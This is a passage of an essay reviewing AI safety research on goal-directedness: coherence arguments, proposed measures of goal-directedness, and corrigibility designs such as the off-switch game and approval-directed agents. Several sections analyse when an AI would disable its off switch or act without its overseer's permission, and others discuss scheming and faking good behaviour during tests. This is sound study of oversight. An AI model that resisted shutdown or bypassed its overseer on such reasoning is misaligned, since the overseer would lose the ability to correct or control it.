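Grace accepted that a coherent agent without goals is logically possible, but objected that what matters is how likely each kind of behaviour is. Shah's construction shows that coherence never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero, which she thought was "hardly saying anything".

Her second objection is that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for roughly what $5 would have bought, since the user can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence. But if its internal workings favour a membership, a better membership and more money, and weigh them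 inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is losing a dollar a week by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to.

Grace uses two parked cars to explain how preferences can differ from behaviour. The couple in one car is happy sitting there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is likely to drive off eventually. Similarly, a twitching creature with conflicting preferences is likely to change, even though its twitching is ideal according to some utility function.

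Pressure to become more coherent could come from the agent itself, from whoever designs or selects it, or from competition with more coherent agents. Grace guessed that this pressure would usually make agents more goal-directed. For example, a creature that trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones would be more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to develop a preference for one particular sequence of trades. It would then waste less and push harder in one direction. She offered these as plausible hypotheses and did not test them.

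She acknowledged that the pressure can't be overwhelming, since humans still violate expected utility theory in well-known puzzles after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI* likewise allows that the pressure may work "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". If a creature has nothing like preferences, the argument doesn't obviously apply to it, although its makers' preferences may have a similar effect. For example, if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you and the AI together have done worse than you could have, so you have a reason to change the AI.

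I think Grace is right that Shah's construction can't settle how an AI will tend to develop. The force she describes, though, makes a system's existing preferences more consistent. It explains how a muddled goal might become clear, but gives much less reason to expect a goal where there was none. A commenter on her essay thought the larger gap was the lack of any account of what it means for a real-world agent to be a coherent maximiser.

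### Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

Shah and Grace both took the step about sure losses more or less for granted. Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. For example, someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance will pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60 pence for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, and so is sure to lose 20 pence. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

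Thornley focused on completeness. An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what he calls a *preferential gap*. Slightly improving one option shows which. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer one if it is raised to $11. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, in which case they have a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

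A trader can try to exploit this. The agent has the egg and the dollar, and the trader offers the album for both. The agent has no preference between them, so it might accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent might accept again, which would leave it a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't force it to accept both trades, and Thornley proposed a rule that prevents the loss, which is never to choose anything you like strictly less than an option you have already turned down. An agent that follows this rule and has given up the egg with the dollar will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley proved that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and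 that it can reason backwards from them. If it lacks that foresight, he argued, its loss may be due to ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so the problem affects those axioms too.

Thornley's critics mostly didn't dispute the mathematics. Some objected to the title, since the theorems he lists do concern coherence in some sense. One thought completeness was reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another reader suggested a system that would need too many resources to compare everything, and one that does nothing when its situation is unlike its training. A more serious objection was that an agent following Thornley's rule fills the gaps in its preferences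 as it makes choices, so after enough of them its preferences will look complete from outside. Thornley replied that such choices don't show that the agent values the options equally. One commenter in a later discussion suggested that the agent behaves roughly as if it had picked a utility function at random and then stuck to it. If that is right, gaps may matter less in practice than the theory suggests, at least for an agent that has already made many choices.

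Thornley's claim that some agents can't be represented as maximisers seems compatible with Shah's claim that every policy can, because the two claims are about different kinds of preferences. Thornley discusses an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is being exploited and we can expect it to change, but if it cares about sequences of trades, nothing is wrong. So we can't predict anything from a coherence argument until we specify what the agent's preferences are about. If they are about whole histories, every agent is a maximiser and the argument rules out no behaviour. If they are about ordinary things such as flavours or money, the argument does rule out some behaviour, but it assumes that the preferences are complete, which has to be argued for separately.

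In June 2024 a reader on the forum LessWrong asked what coherence arguments prove about how agents behave, after looking for a detailed refutation of Thornley and finding none. The respondent who answered most fully conceded much of Thornley's point but disagreed with some details. The classic theorems show that an agent with certain properties, such as having no circular preferences, maximises expected utility. None starts from the assumption that an agent is powerful. Proving that powerful agents maximise expected utility would first require a mathematical definition of a powerful agent, and the respondent thought the best candidate was steering things far away in space and time. The respondent also knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, as any real system would be.

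### Which steps survive

The claim that a superintelligence won't accept losses that people can spot still holds almost entirely, since Thornley's agent avoids them too. The claim that only a utility maximiser can avoid them fails, at least for preferences about ordinary goods and without a further argument that preferences must be complete. If preferences are about whole histories, that claim is true, but only because every agent then counts as a utility maximiser.

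So the claim that an advanced AI "will look like a maximiser" is either trivial or unproven, and the danger in step 4 comes only from maximisers whose utility functions concern things like resources or the state of the distant future. Shah's objection to inferring this danger from the first claim still stands. The force Grace describes remains a reason to expect systems with rough preferences to become more consistent, though nobody has measured how strong it is. Whether advanced AI will have such preferences in the first place depends on what its developers build and how they train it.

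## Later definitions and measures of goal-directedness

A developer who claims to have built a useful AI without goals needs a way to show that it has none. Shah's intuitions can't show this, because they conflict even in cases as simple as a pocket calculator. Other researchers have since tried to make the concept of goal-directedness precise, first by collecting what people mean by it and later by trying to measure it.

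### Five properties

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goals and derived five tests for any proposed definition of goal-directedness. A thermostat meant to keep a room at 20 degrees illustrates each test.

1. Only some utility functions count as goals. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" can be a goal, but "do whatever this wiring does" can't, because then every device would have one.
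2. Describing a system by its goal should help to predict it, and should help more if the system is more goal-directed. For the thermostat it helps very little. "It wants 20 degrees" predicts no more than "it turns the heating on below 19 and off above 21".
3. A goal-directed system adapts when its surroundings change. The thermostat heats for longer if someone opens a window. But if an engineer wires it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will go on cooling a cold room.
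4. A more goal-directed system looks further ahead. The thermostat responds only to the present temperature, while a caretaker who has read the forecast will warm the building before a cold night.
5. A more goal-directed system reaches its goal more efficiently. The thermostat lets the room drift between 19 and 21 degrees, and a controller that allowed for the heater's delay would stay closer to 20. The test is about efficiency and requires only a little ability, since a weak chess player may be trying to win just as much as a strong one.

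The fourth test comes almost entirely from AI safety. Psychologists will call a rat goal-directed even if it plans only as far as its next piece of food, but the misspecified goal argument applies only to systems that plan over the long term.

Shah thought the review gave a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but he wanted a definition that would help him reason about AI risk and doubted that one built this way would help much. He would choose whichever definition made the risk argument work best. Another commenter added that if no definition made it work, the argument was wrong. The reviewers replied that proving no such definition exists would be extremely hard, and that it was more practical to identify the common meaning and then check the argument against it.

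I think Shah's approach suits the search for alternatives better. If a definition captures the property the risk argument depends on, the argument doesn't apply to systems outside the definition. A definition based on ordinary usage could exclude systems to which the argument still applies.

### Behaviour or internal structure

Researchers also disagree about where to look for a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires, regardless of what happens inside it, whenever this helps us predict it better than working from its physics or design would. He called this the *intentional stance* and was willing to apply it even to thermostats.

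Others think a goal-directed system must work in a certain way internally. In 2020 Richard Ngo listed six traits, which a system can have to varying degrees. The system understands that it is part of the world, considers possible plans, chooses between them by their consequences, cares about effects that are large or far off, acts as a unified whole, and changes its plans when circumstances change. A thermostat has none of the first five traits and perhaps a little of the sixth.

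The behavioural view has a practical advantage, because anyone can observe what a system does, while nobody can yet read a large neural network the way a programmer reads code. But in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why observing behaviour may not be enough. A system that fails may lack ability rather than a goal, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well during a test because behaving well serves that goal. Ngo also argued that the advanced systems people worry about don't exist yet, so to forecast whether they will have goals we need to know how training produces goals.

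Within the structural view, Joe Carlsmith distinguished "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness in his 2023 report on *scheming*, in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training to gain power later. In a system with clean goal-directedness, one part represents the goal and separate machinery works out how to achieve whatever goal that part contains. The minimax program for noughts and crosses is like this, because the same search works with any scoring rule. A system with messy goal-directedness has no such part. Its behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, drives and rules of thumb that together tend to bring about some outcome. People seem to be like this. Someone on a diet may refuse cake at home and eat it at every party, and there is no single place in their brain where "lose weight" could be changed to "gain weight".

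Engineers might be able to find and correct a clean system's goal, but the system will pursue a flawed goal with all of its ability. A messy system may pursue its goals less consistently, but it has no single part that engineers could inspect or repair. The pressure towards consistency that Grace described could also make a messy system cleaner over time.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Laurent Orseau and colleagues had already tried in 2018 to turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They compared two explanations of a path through a small grid, one in which a simple mechanical rule produced it and one in which an agent with a goal did. Their method classified running in circles as mechanical and heading straight for one zone as goal-directed.

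In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by assuming that it acts at random.

To calculate it, we need to know what pursuing U would look like. If we assumed perfect pursuit, a clumsy agent would seem to have no goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success an agent could have, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, these policies have the form

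m(d | s) = exp(β · u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · u(d′, s)),

where s is what the agent observes, d is an action, u(d, s) is the expected utility of that action, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better action more and more often. If there are n actions to choose from, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[ log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ],

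where E is the average over the actions the system actually takes. If it makes several decisions, we add up the terms and let u include the later utility that an action leads to.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If we predict its moves by tossing a coin, each move has a predicted probability of one half, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. If we use a model mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability q, the average log probability of the real mouse's moves is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q).

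| How often the model mouse goes towards the cheese | Average log probability of the real mouse's moves | Gain over a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.59 | 0.10 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 95% | −0.64 | 0.05 |

The model mouse with β = log 2 gives the best prediction, because it goes to the cheese as often as the real mouse does. The score is therefore 0.19 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

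The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for a goal. At 0.19 nats, each move we watch multiplies the odds in favour of a cheese-seeking mouse over a random one by about 1.2 on average. If the odds start even, they are about 7 to 1 after ten moves. With the perfect mouse, each move doubles the odds, so they reach 1,024 to 1 after ten moves. Larger problems leave room for more evidence, so their maximum score is higher.

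MEG doesn't change if we multiply the utility function by a constant, since β adjusts to compensate. It is zero for variables the system can't affect. For example, a thermostat disconnected from the heating scores zero on room temperature, whatever its switch does. If we don't know the goal, we can choose some variables, try every utility function over them, and take the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid Shah's objection that every policy maximises something through their choice of variables. A robot that always twitches gets a perfect score if utility functions can depend on its own actions, so they recommend leaving those out. The robot is still a problem if we measure it against the number of coins it gets from its lever. It does as badly as possible, but the formula gives the worst possible policy the same top score as the best, which over three steps is 3 × 0.69 = 2.08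 nats. MacDermott and colleagues noticed this and suggested making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. The robot would then look as if it were trying to avoid coins, though all it does is twitch. To tell the difference, we would have to rewire the lever so that twitching released the coins, and see whether the robot kept twitching.

### What a low score can't show

MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent on a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for the true reward also fell, even though the agent played optimally, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when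 the program searched for a utility function instead of being given the true reward. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

The measure also reflects only observed behaviour, a more serious limitation for Shah's purposes. His two noughts-and-crosses programs would have the same score until the rules changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. They also warned that the score may be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something nobody thought to measure.

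One of their theorems makes long-term goals easier to detect. If an agent's actions now can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then the agent scores at least as high on goal-directedness toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. So an agent with a distant goal will also show some goal-directedness toward the near future. But "tomorrow's state" has to include every route by which the agent could affect next week, and outside a small grid world nobody can list them all.

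A low score for goal-directedness doesn't show that a system is safe, although a high score is a reason to worry. Anyone who argues for an alternative design needs evidence that a goal is absent, which is much harder to get than evidence that one is present.

### Comparing ways to produce a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from how a policy might have come about. They compare three ways to produce one:

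- pick a policy at random;
- pick a reward function at random, then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it;
- do the same with a *sparse* reward function, which gives rewards in only a few places, so that a good policy has to plan further ahead to reach them.

Under one definition, a policy is goal-directed to the extent that choosing a reward at random and optimizing for it is more likely to produce that policy than choosing a policy at random. Suppose a robot in a kitchen or a hall can either stay where it is or move to the other room. It has four possible policies: always stay, always switch, go to the kitchen and remain there, or go to the hall and remain there. Choosing a policy at random gives each a probability of one quarter. If we instead give each room a random reward, one room will be better, and the best policy is to go there and stay. The kitchen and hall policies then each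 have a probability of one half, which is 2 times their probability under random choice. The other two policies have a probability of 0, so their ratio is 0.

In larger environments nobody can calculate these probabilities directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If it gives a probability p that the policy came from optimising a reward, the ratio is p/(1 − p). A p of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, and a p of 0.8 gives 4. They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less and kept more states within reach, which fits earlier work on why optimal policies tend to seek power. They also tried a looser version on language models.

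The classifier may have learned something real, but it counts as goal-directedness only by definition. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which policies are truly goal-directed, so they judge the classifier by whether it works on new data.

Their definition resembles a simplified version of one by Vanessa Kosoy. On hers, a policy has at least g units of goal-directed intelligence if there is some goal for which every policy that achieves it at least as well takes at least g more bits to describe than the goal does. This handles Shah's construction because a utility function that copies a policy takes about as many bits to describe as the policy, so g is close to zero for that goal. But there is no general method for calculating the shortest description, so Kosoy's definition is exact but not a practical test.

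### The eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that none of these measures can be objective. On their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

Their main argument is that behaviour doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Its behaviour in the maze fits all of these, and we can keep adding details. The widened target in MacDermott and colleagues' grid is an example from the measure's own results. Rajcic and Søgaard add that Dennett's stance allows several interpretations to be equally valid if they predict equally well, so a measure based on it can't show that one goal is the true one.

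They also object that the model behind MEG has only one agent. If two mice each choose a direction by guessing what the other will do, the calculation quickly becomes infeasible. This seems right, but the objection is about how hard MEG is to calculate, and many objective quantities are too hard to calculate.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But this is weak evidence about goals in general, because networks that do the same thing can have very different weights. Researchers who look for goals usually study a network's activations, the values it computes while running.

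Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found something like a goal inside a language model that was writing code. They required a state that the model forms before it acts, can carry out in different ways, and keeps until the task is done. When they copied such a state into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step in that language. However, the model seems to repeatedly work out its current aim from its instructions instead of carrying a single state forward. The researchers conclude that it has a goal on some philosophical accounts but not on others, such as those that require a lasting intention. So whether the model has a goal still depends partly on the definition, even with a better view of its internal workings, much as Rajcic and Søgaard would expect.

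Their argument does show that we have to specify a goal before we can ask how goal-directed a system is. But a relative measure can still be objective. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but everyone who measures from the platform gets the same answer. Similarly, everyone who chooses the same mouse, maze and utility function will get 0.19. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the general worry that goals are only interpretations in a similar way, by saying that the measure makes the interpretation explicit by naming the candidate goal.

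Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them, though they prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations. Some newer work is closer to a checklist, such as a test by Chiappetta and Mahari in the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The test draws on American case law and philosophy to rate a system's purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. For purpose, a system that only reacts gets 0, one that can restate a goal but is easy to redirect gets 1, and one that keeps to its goal within a single context gets 2. The levels are meant as thresholds for managing risk, so the test doesn't have to settle what a goal is.

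The safety question is also narrower than the philosophical one. It is mainly whether a system acts to stay switched on, gain money or computing power, or avoid correction, and its exact goal matters much less. Researchers can choose these outcomes as the variables to measure, give the system chances to pursue them, and count how often it does. If it never does, that result covers only the situations tested. A claim about other situations has to rest on how the system works: where its goals come from, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts at all.

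## AI that takes its goals from people

In Shah's view, an AI system could act in the world, driving cars or running a warehouse, without having a goal of its own. It could, for example, do what a particular person would do in its place. Several proposals from the 2010s describe systems of this kind, whose purpose comes from a person and is supposed to change when that person changes their mind.

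In a comment under *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah sorted AI systems into three types. Systems that maximise a known, definite utility function are clearly goal-directed, and systems that maximise no simple utility function are clearly not. The third type falls in between. These systems maximise a utility function that they are uncertain about and have to learn from people. For example, an assistant might buy groceries for a client and learn her tastes from what she leaves in the fridge. Shah found it unclear whether to call this type goal-directed, because it pursues a goal that belongs to someone else.

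### Following instructions with common sense

One of Shah's candidates for a safe and useful design takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. Suppose someone asks a household robot to paint her kitchen blue, then changes her mind after it has painted one wall. A robot that maximised the blueness of the kitchen would have a reason to prevent her from changing the instruction. Shah's instruction-follower would stop painting, because it would understand that people who give instructions want to remain able to change them. He suggested that such a system might infer and follow human norms, which are probably much easier to learn than human values.

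This robot may still have a goal. The goal "paint the kitchen blue" predicts that it will fetch more paint when the tin is empty, but not that it will stop when she objects. The goal "do what she asks, as she means it" predicts both. That goal is short and works in new situations, so the robot seems to be goal-directed by the test in Shah's first essay.

Shah recognised that one could describe the system as maximising how well it follows orders without doing anything people would reliably judge crazy. He did not want anyone to build it that way, because that would bring back the worry about getting the goal slightly wrong. He hoped that common sense could instead be part of how the system reasons, leaving no separate utility function to get wrong, but he had no design for such a system.

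### The off-switch game

Shah's middle type has a worked-out theory, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). In CIRL, a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's utility function, but only the person knows what it is, and the robot learns about it from what she does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this framework in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a robot would let someone turn it off.

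The robot has thought of an action and now has three options. It can act immediately, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to her. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and she always chooses correctly, she will allow the action when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −8, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot does best by waiting, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

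Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of what the robot expects to gain in the good cases (0.5 × 10 = 5) and what it expects to lose in the bad ones (0.5 × 8 = 4). Here the advantage is 4, the difference between the expected value of waiting (5) and that of acting without waiting (1).

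This works only because her decision gives the robot information. If the switch were instead triggered at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 and acting would be worth 1, so the robot would do better to act.

People also make mistakes. Let e be the probability that she chooses wrongly. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

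0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × (−8) × e = 5 − 9e.

If she is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 4.1, still much better than acting immediately. At e = 4/9 it is worth 1, the same as acting immediately, and if she errs more often than that, the robot does better to act without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think the car should not offer the child an off switch, because a toddler could hardly tell whether anything was wrong with the driving.

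The toddler example also shows that the robot's confidence matters, because it is very clear what the car should do. The following figures repeat the calculation for a robot that is more confident its action is worth +10.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
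| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 44% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure will therefore not wait for someone who makes a mistake one time in a hundred. This is a serious limitation, because a robot that learns well will become more confident and so have less reason to leave its off switch alone. The result doesn't depend much on the details of the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

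A more uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone more reliably but does less for its owner, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

### When the AI knows things the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that the robot's best choice may be to bypass the person, even one who never makes a mistake.

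In their example, a user wants an assistant program to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained some code, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
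| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because on average the code is worth −1 to her. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2. Averaged over both users, this policy is worth 1. If the assistant instead runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, the four combinations of user and code are worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 1.75. So an assistant with exactly the same interests as the user sometimes acts without permission.

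Garber and colleagues showed that two obvious remedies, giving the person more information and giving the AI less, sometimes lead the AI to defer less often. Limited communication between them can have the same effect. The problem goes away if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, because it can then always leave the decision to the person. But that would be hard to achieve with a system that knows far more than its overseer, which is the case that worries people most.

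### The assistant and the racing-car tuner

Even if the theory worked perfectly, someone would have to build a system whose goal was for the person to get what she wants. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the brain, asked Shah how one could be sure the AI had that goal and not a substitute that differs from it in new situations. Shah thought the criticism reasonable. If the AI's method of inferring preferences from behaviour is inaccurate, which he thought quite likely, the AI will learn some other goal, possibly with catastrophic results. The misspecified goal argument then applies to the rule for learning the goal.

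Byrnes also compared an assistant whose goal is that its human overseer achieves her goals with an agent whose goal is that a racing car goes as fast as possible. The assistant has to observe the overseer to learn, say, what food she likes, and the other agent has to observe the car to learn how its engine responds to different fuels and its tyres to different weather. Byrnes saw little fundamental difference between them, since both have a fixed goal and gather information about how to achieve it. But he thought there was a "super-important practical difference" in that the assistant's goal doesn't seem to lead to dangerous instrumental subgoals. Shah agreed.

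The off-switch game explains this difference. The tuner learns something about engines if the car breaks down but still aims to go fast, while an assistant told to stop by its overseer learns something about what it should be aiming at. The assistant is therefore goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and it is safe only as long as it treats the overseer's objections as evidence.

### Christiano's corrigible AI

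Paul Christiano, whose ideas strongly influenced Shah's essays, wanted a system that would turn off for a simpler reason. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it accepts correction, and many had used the word mainly for narrow behaviour such as respecting an off switch. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano used it much more broadly, for an AI that helps its overseer work out whether she built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, and remain in control of her resources.

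He proposes to achieve this with what he calls an *act-based* agent, which considers the overseer's short-term preferences about what it does now and does not try to bring about her long-term values. Those preferences usually include wanting the AI to accept correction. If she presses the off button, the agent turns off because she prefers it to. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't need to learn anything from the press.

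Omohundro treated agents with preferences about their own utility functions as an exception to the rule that AI will protect its goals. Christiano expected this exception to be the norm for powerful AI, because an overseer will generally have views on whether her AI should resist modification.

Christiano also argued that corrigibility can survive errors. An AI that tries to share its overseer's long-term values but gets them slightly wrong has a reason to stop her from correcting it, and he thought CIRL had the same weakness. If an act-based agent has a slightly wrong picture of what she wants, that picture probably still includes her wish for it to be more accurate, so the agent will help her improve it. If it designs a successor, it will try to make that successor serve her preferences too. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that starts close enough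 to corrigible will tend to become more so.

How well an AI must understand what people want depends on how hard the relevant predictions are. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano points out that someone needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that a user would not approve of being killed. He made a similar argument about deception. If an AI is considering an action because it would mislead the overseer, predicting that she would object shouldn't be hard, and is certainly easier than devising the deception. A smarter system should also make fewer mistakes of this kind.

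However, as Christiano acknowledged, this argument covers only situations similar to those in training. A learned predictor can fail in other situations, and learned corrigibility does not protect against this. He also reported Yudkowsky's objection that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave very differently when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would influence how the AI reasons without the AI having to consider it explicitly. Neither had a system on which to test this.

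Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, doubts that corrigibility will emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), he and Ram Potham propose making corrigibility the AI's only goal. They think the usual mistake is to add it as a constraint on some other goal, such as making the world good, because the other goal then gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Such an AI would still have a goal, but one that should not lead it to protect itself. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms, essentially no one had tested the idea with training runs or benchmarks.

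### Imitating a person

Shah's first example of an agent without a goal of its own was a system that learns to behave as a particular person would. Such a system could also reason as that person does, but for longer than they could. For example, a system imitating an engineer might spend the equivalent of a year on a design she had a week to finish. It could make better decisions than she does without anyone having to write down a utility function.

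Wei Dai objected that an AI that imitates a goal-directed person will have to be goal-directed too. Suppose an AI has learned to run a shop by watching the owner, but has never seen her deal with a flood, and the street floods. Dai argued that to predict what she would do, the AI must do the same kind of computation as she would, which means working out how to save the stock. If it can't do this, it seems more like a tool than an agent.

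Dai suggested that Shah might mean only that people are not entirely goal-directed, so their imitators need not be either. Shah agreed and thought this was enough to support his claim. He also offered the intuition that if his assistant pursues goal X when he does, then switches to goal Y when he does, the assistant was directed all along at whatever goal he had, rather than at X.

Another commenter asked what would make the assistant switch goals, arguing that a network trained on someone pursuing X would probably go on pursuing X after the person had changed goals, unless it had also learned the process that led to the change. Shah agreed with the analysis and said he had been imagining a system that includes continuing training. This condition is important because an imitator released without further updates is no longer affected by new behaviour from the person it imitates.

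Shah said that such a system would not be exactly as goal-directed as the person, because it would be uncertain about what the person would do. It would gain the resources it had seen the person gain. It would take a new kind of resource only if it was confident that the person would, and would otherwise look for more evidence, for example by asking. But Shah noted that this assumes a form of imitation learning that can represent and resolve its own uncertainty. With the methods in use at the time, the system would extrapolate in some unknown way, and might take the resource, leave it alone, or burn it so that nobody else could have it.

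Another participant pointed out a difference between a person and an imitator that doesn't depend on uncertainty. A person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving her own aims, while a more capable imitator should only get better at imitating the person as she was. This is reassuring, but it limits how useful imitation can be. Running the imitated reasoning for longer gets around some of that limit, but takes the system further from anything the person has done. Christiano raised a related concern about asking what he would say if he thought for a very long time. The process might change his priorities or convince him that he was living in a simulation. He expected a few hours of thought at his own desk to be much safer.

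### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Christiano proposed a way to get more out of a system than imitation allows. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike an imitator, Arthur can take an action that Hugh would never have thought of, as long as Hugh would approve of it. But Arthur can't use a plan whose merits Hugh wouldn't see. When playing chess, Arthur makes the moves that look best to Hugh, which may not be the best moves.

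Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be relatively harmless. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly, and Hugh can notice and fix it. An AI that maximises a careless statement of Hugh's values would have a reason to hide the problem from him.

Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a needless detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating rises to at least 0.995 while crossing stays at 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

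Arthur still searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, and Dai thought this made the design riskier than imitation. An imitator predicts one action, whereas Arthur's search favours actions whose ratings are predicted too high. Suppose one in a thousand possible actions is bad but mistakenly gets a very high predicted rating. Someone who thinks of five options has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including such an action. A program that compares 10,000 options will almost certainly find at least one, and will choose it over all the good ones.

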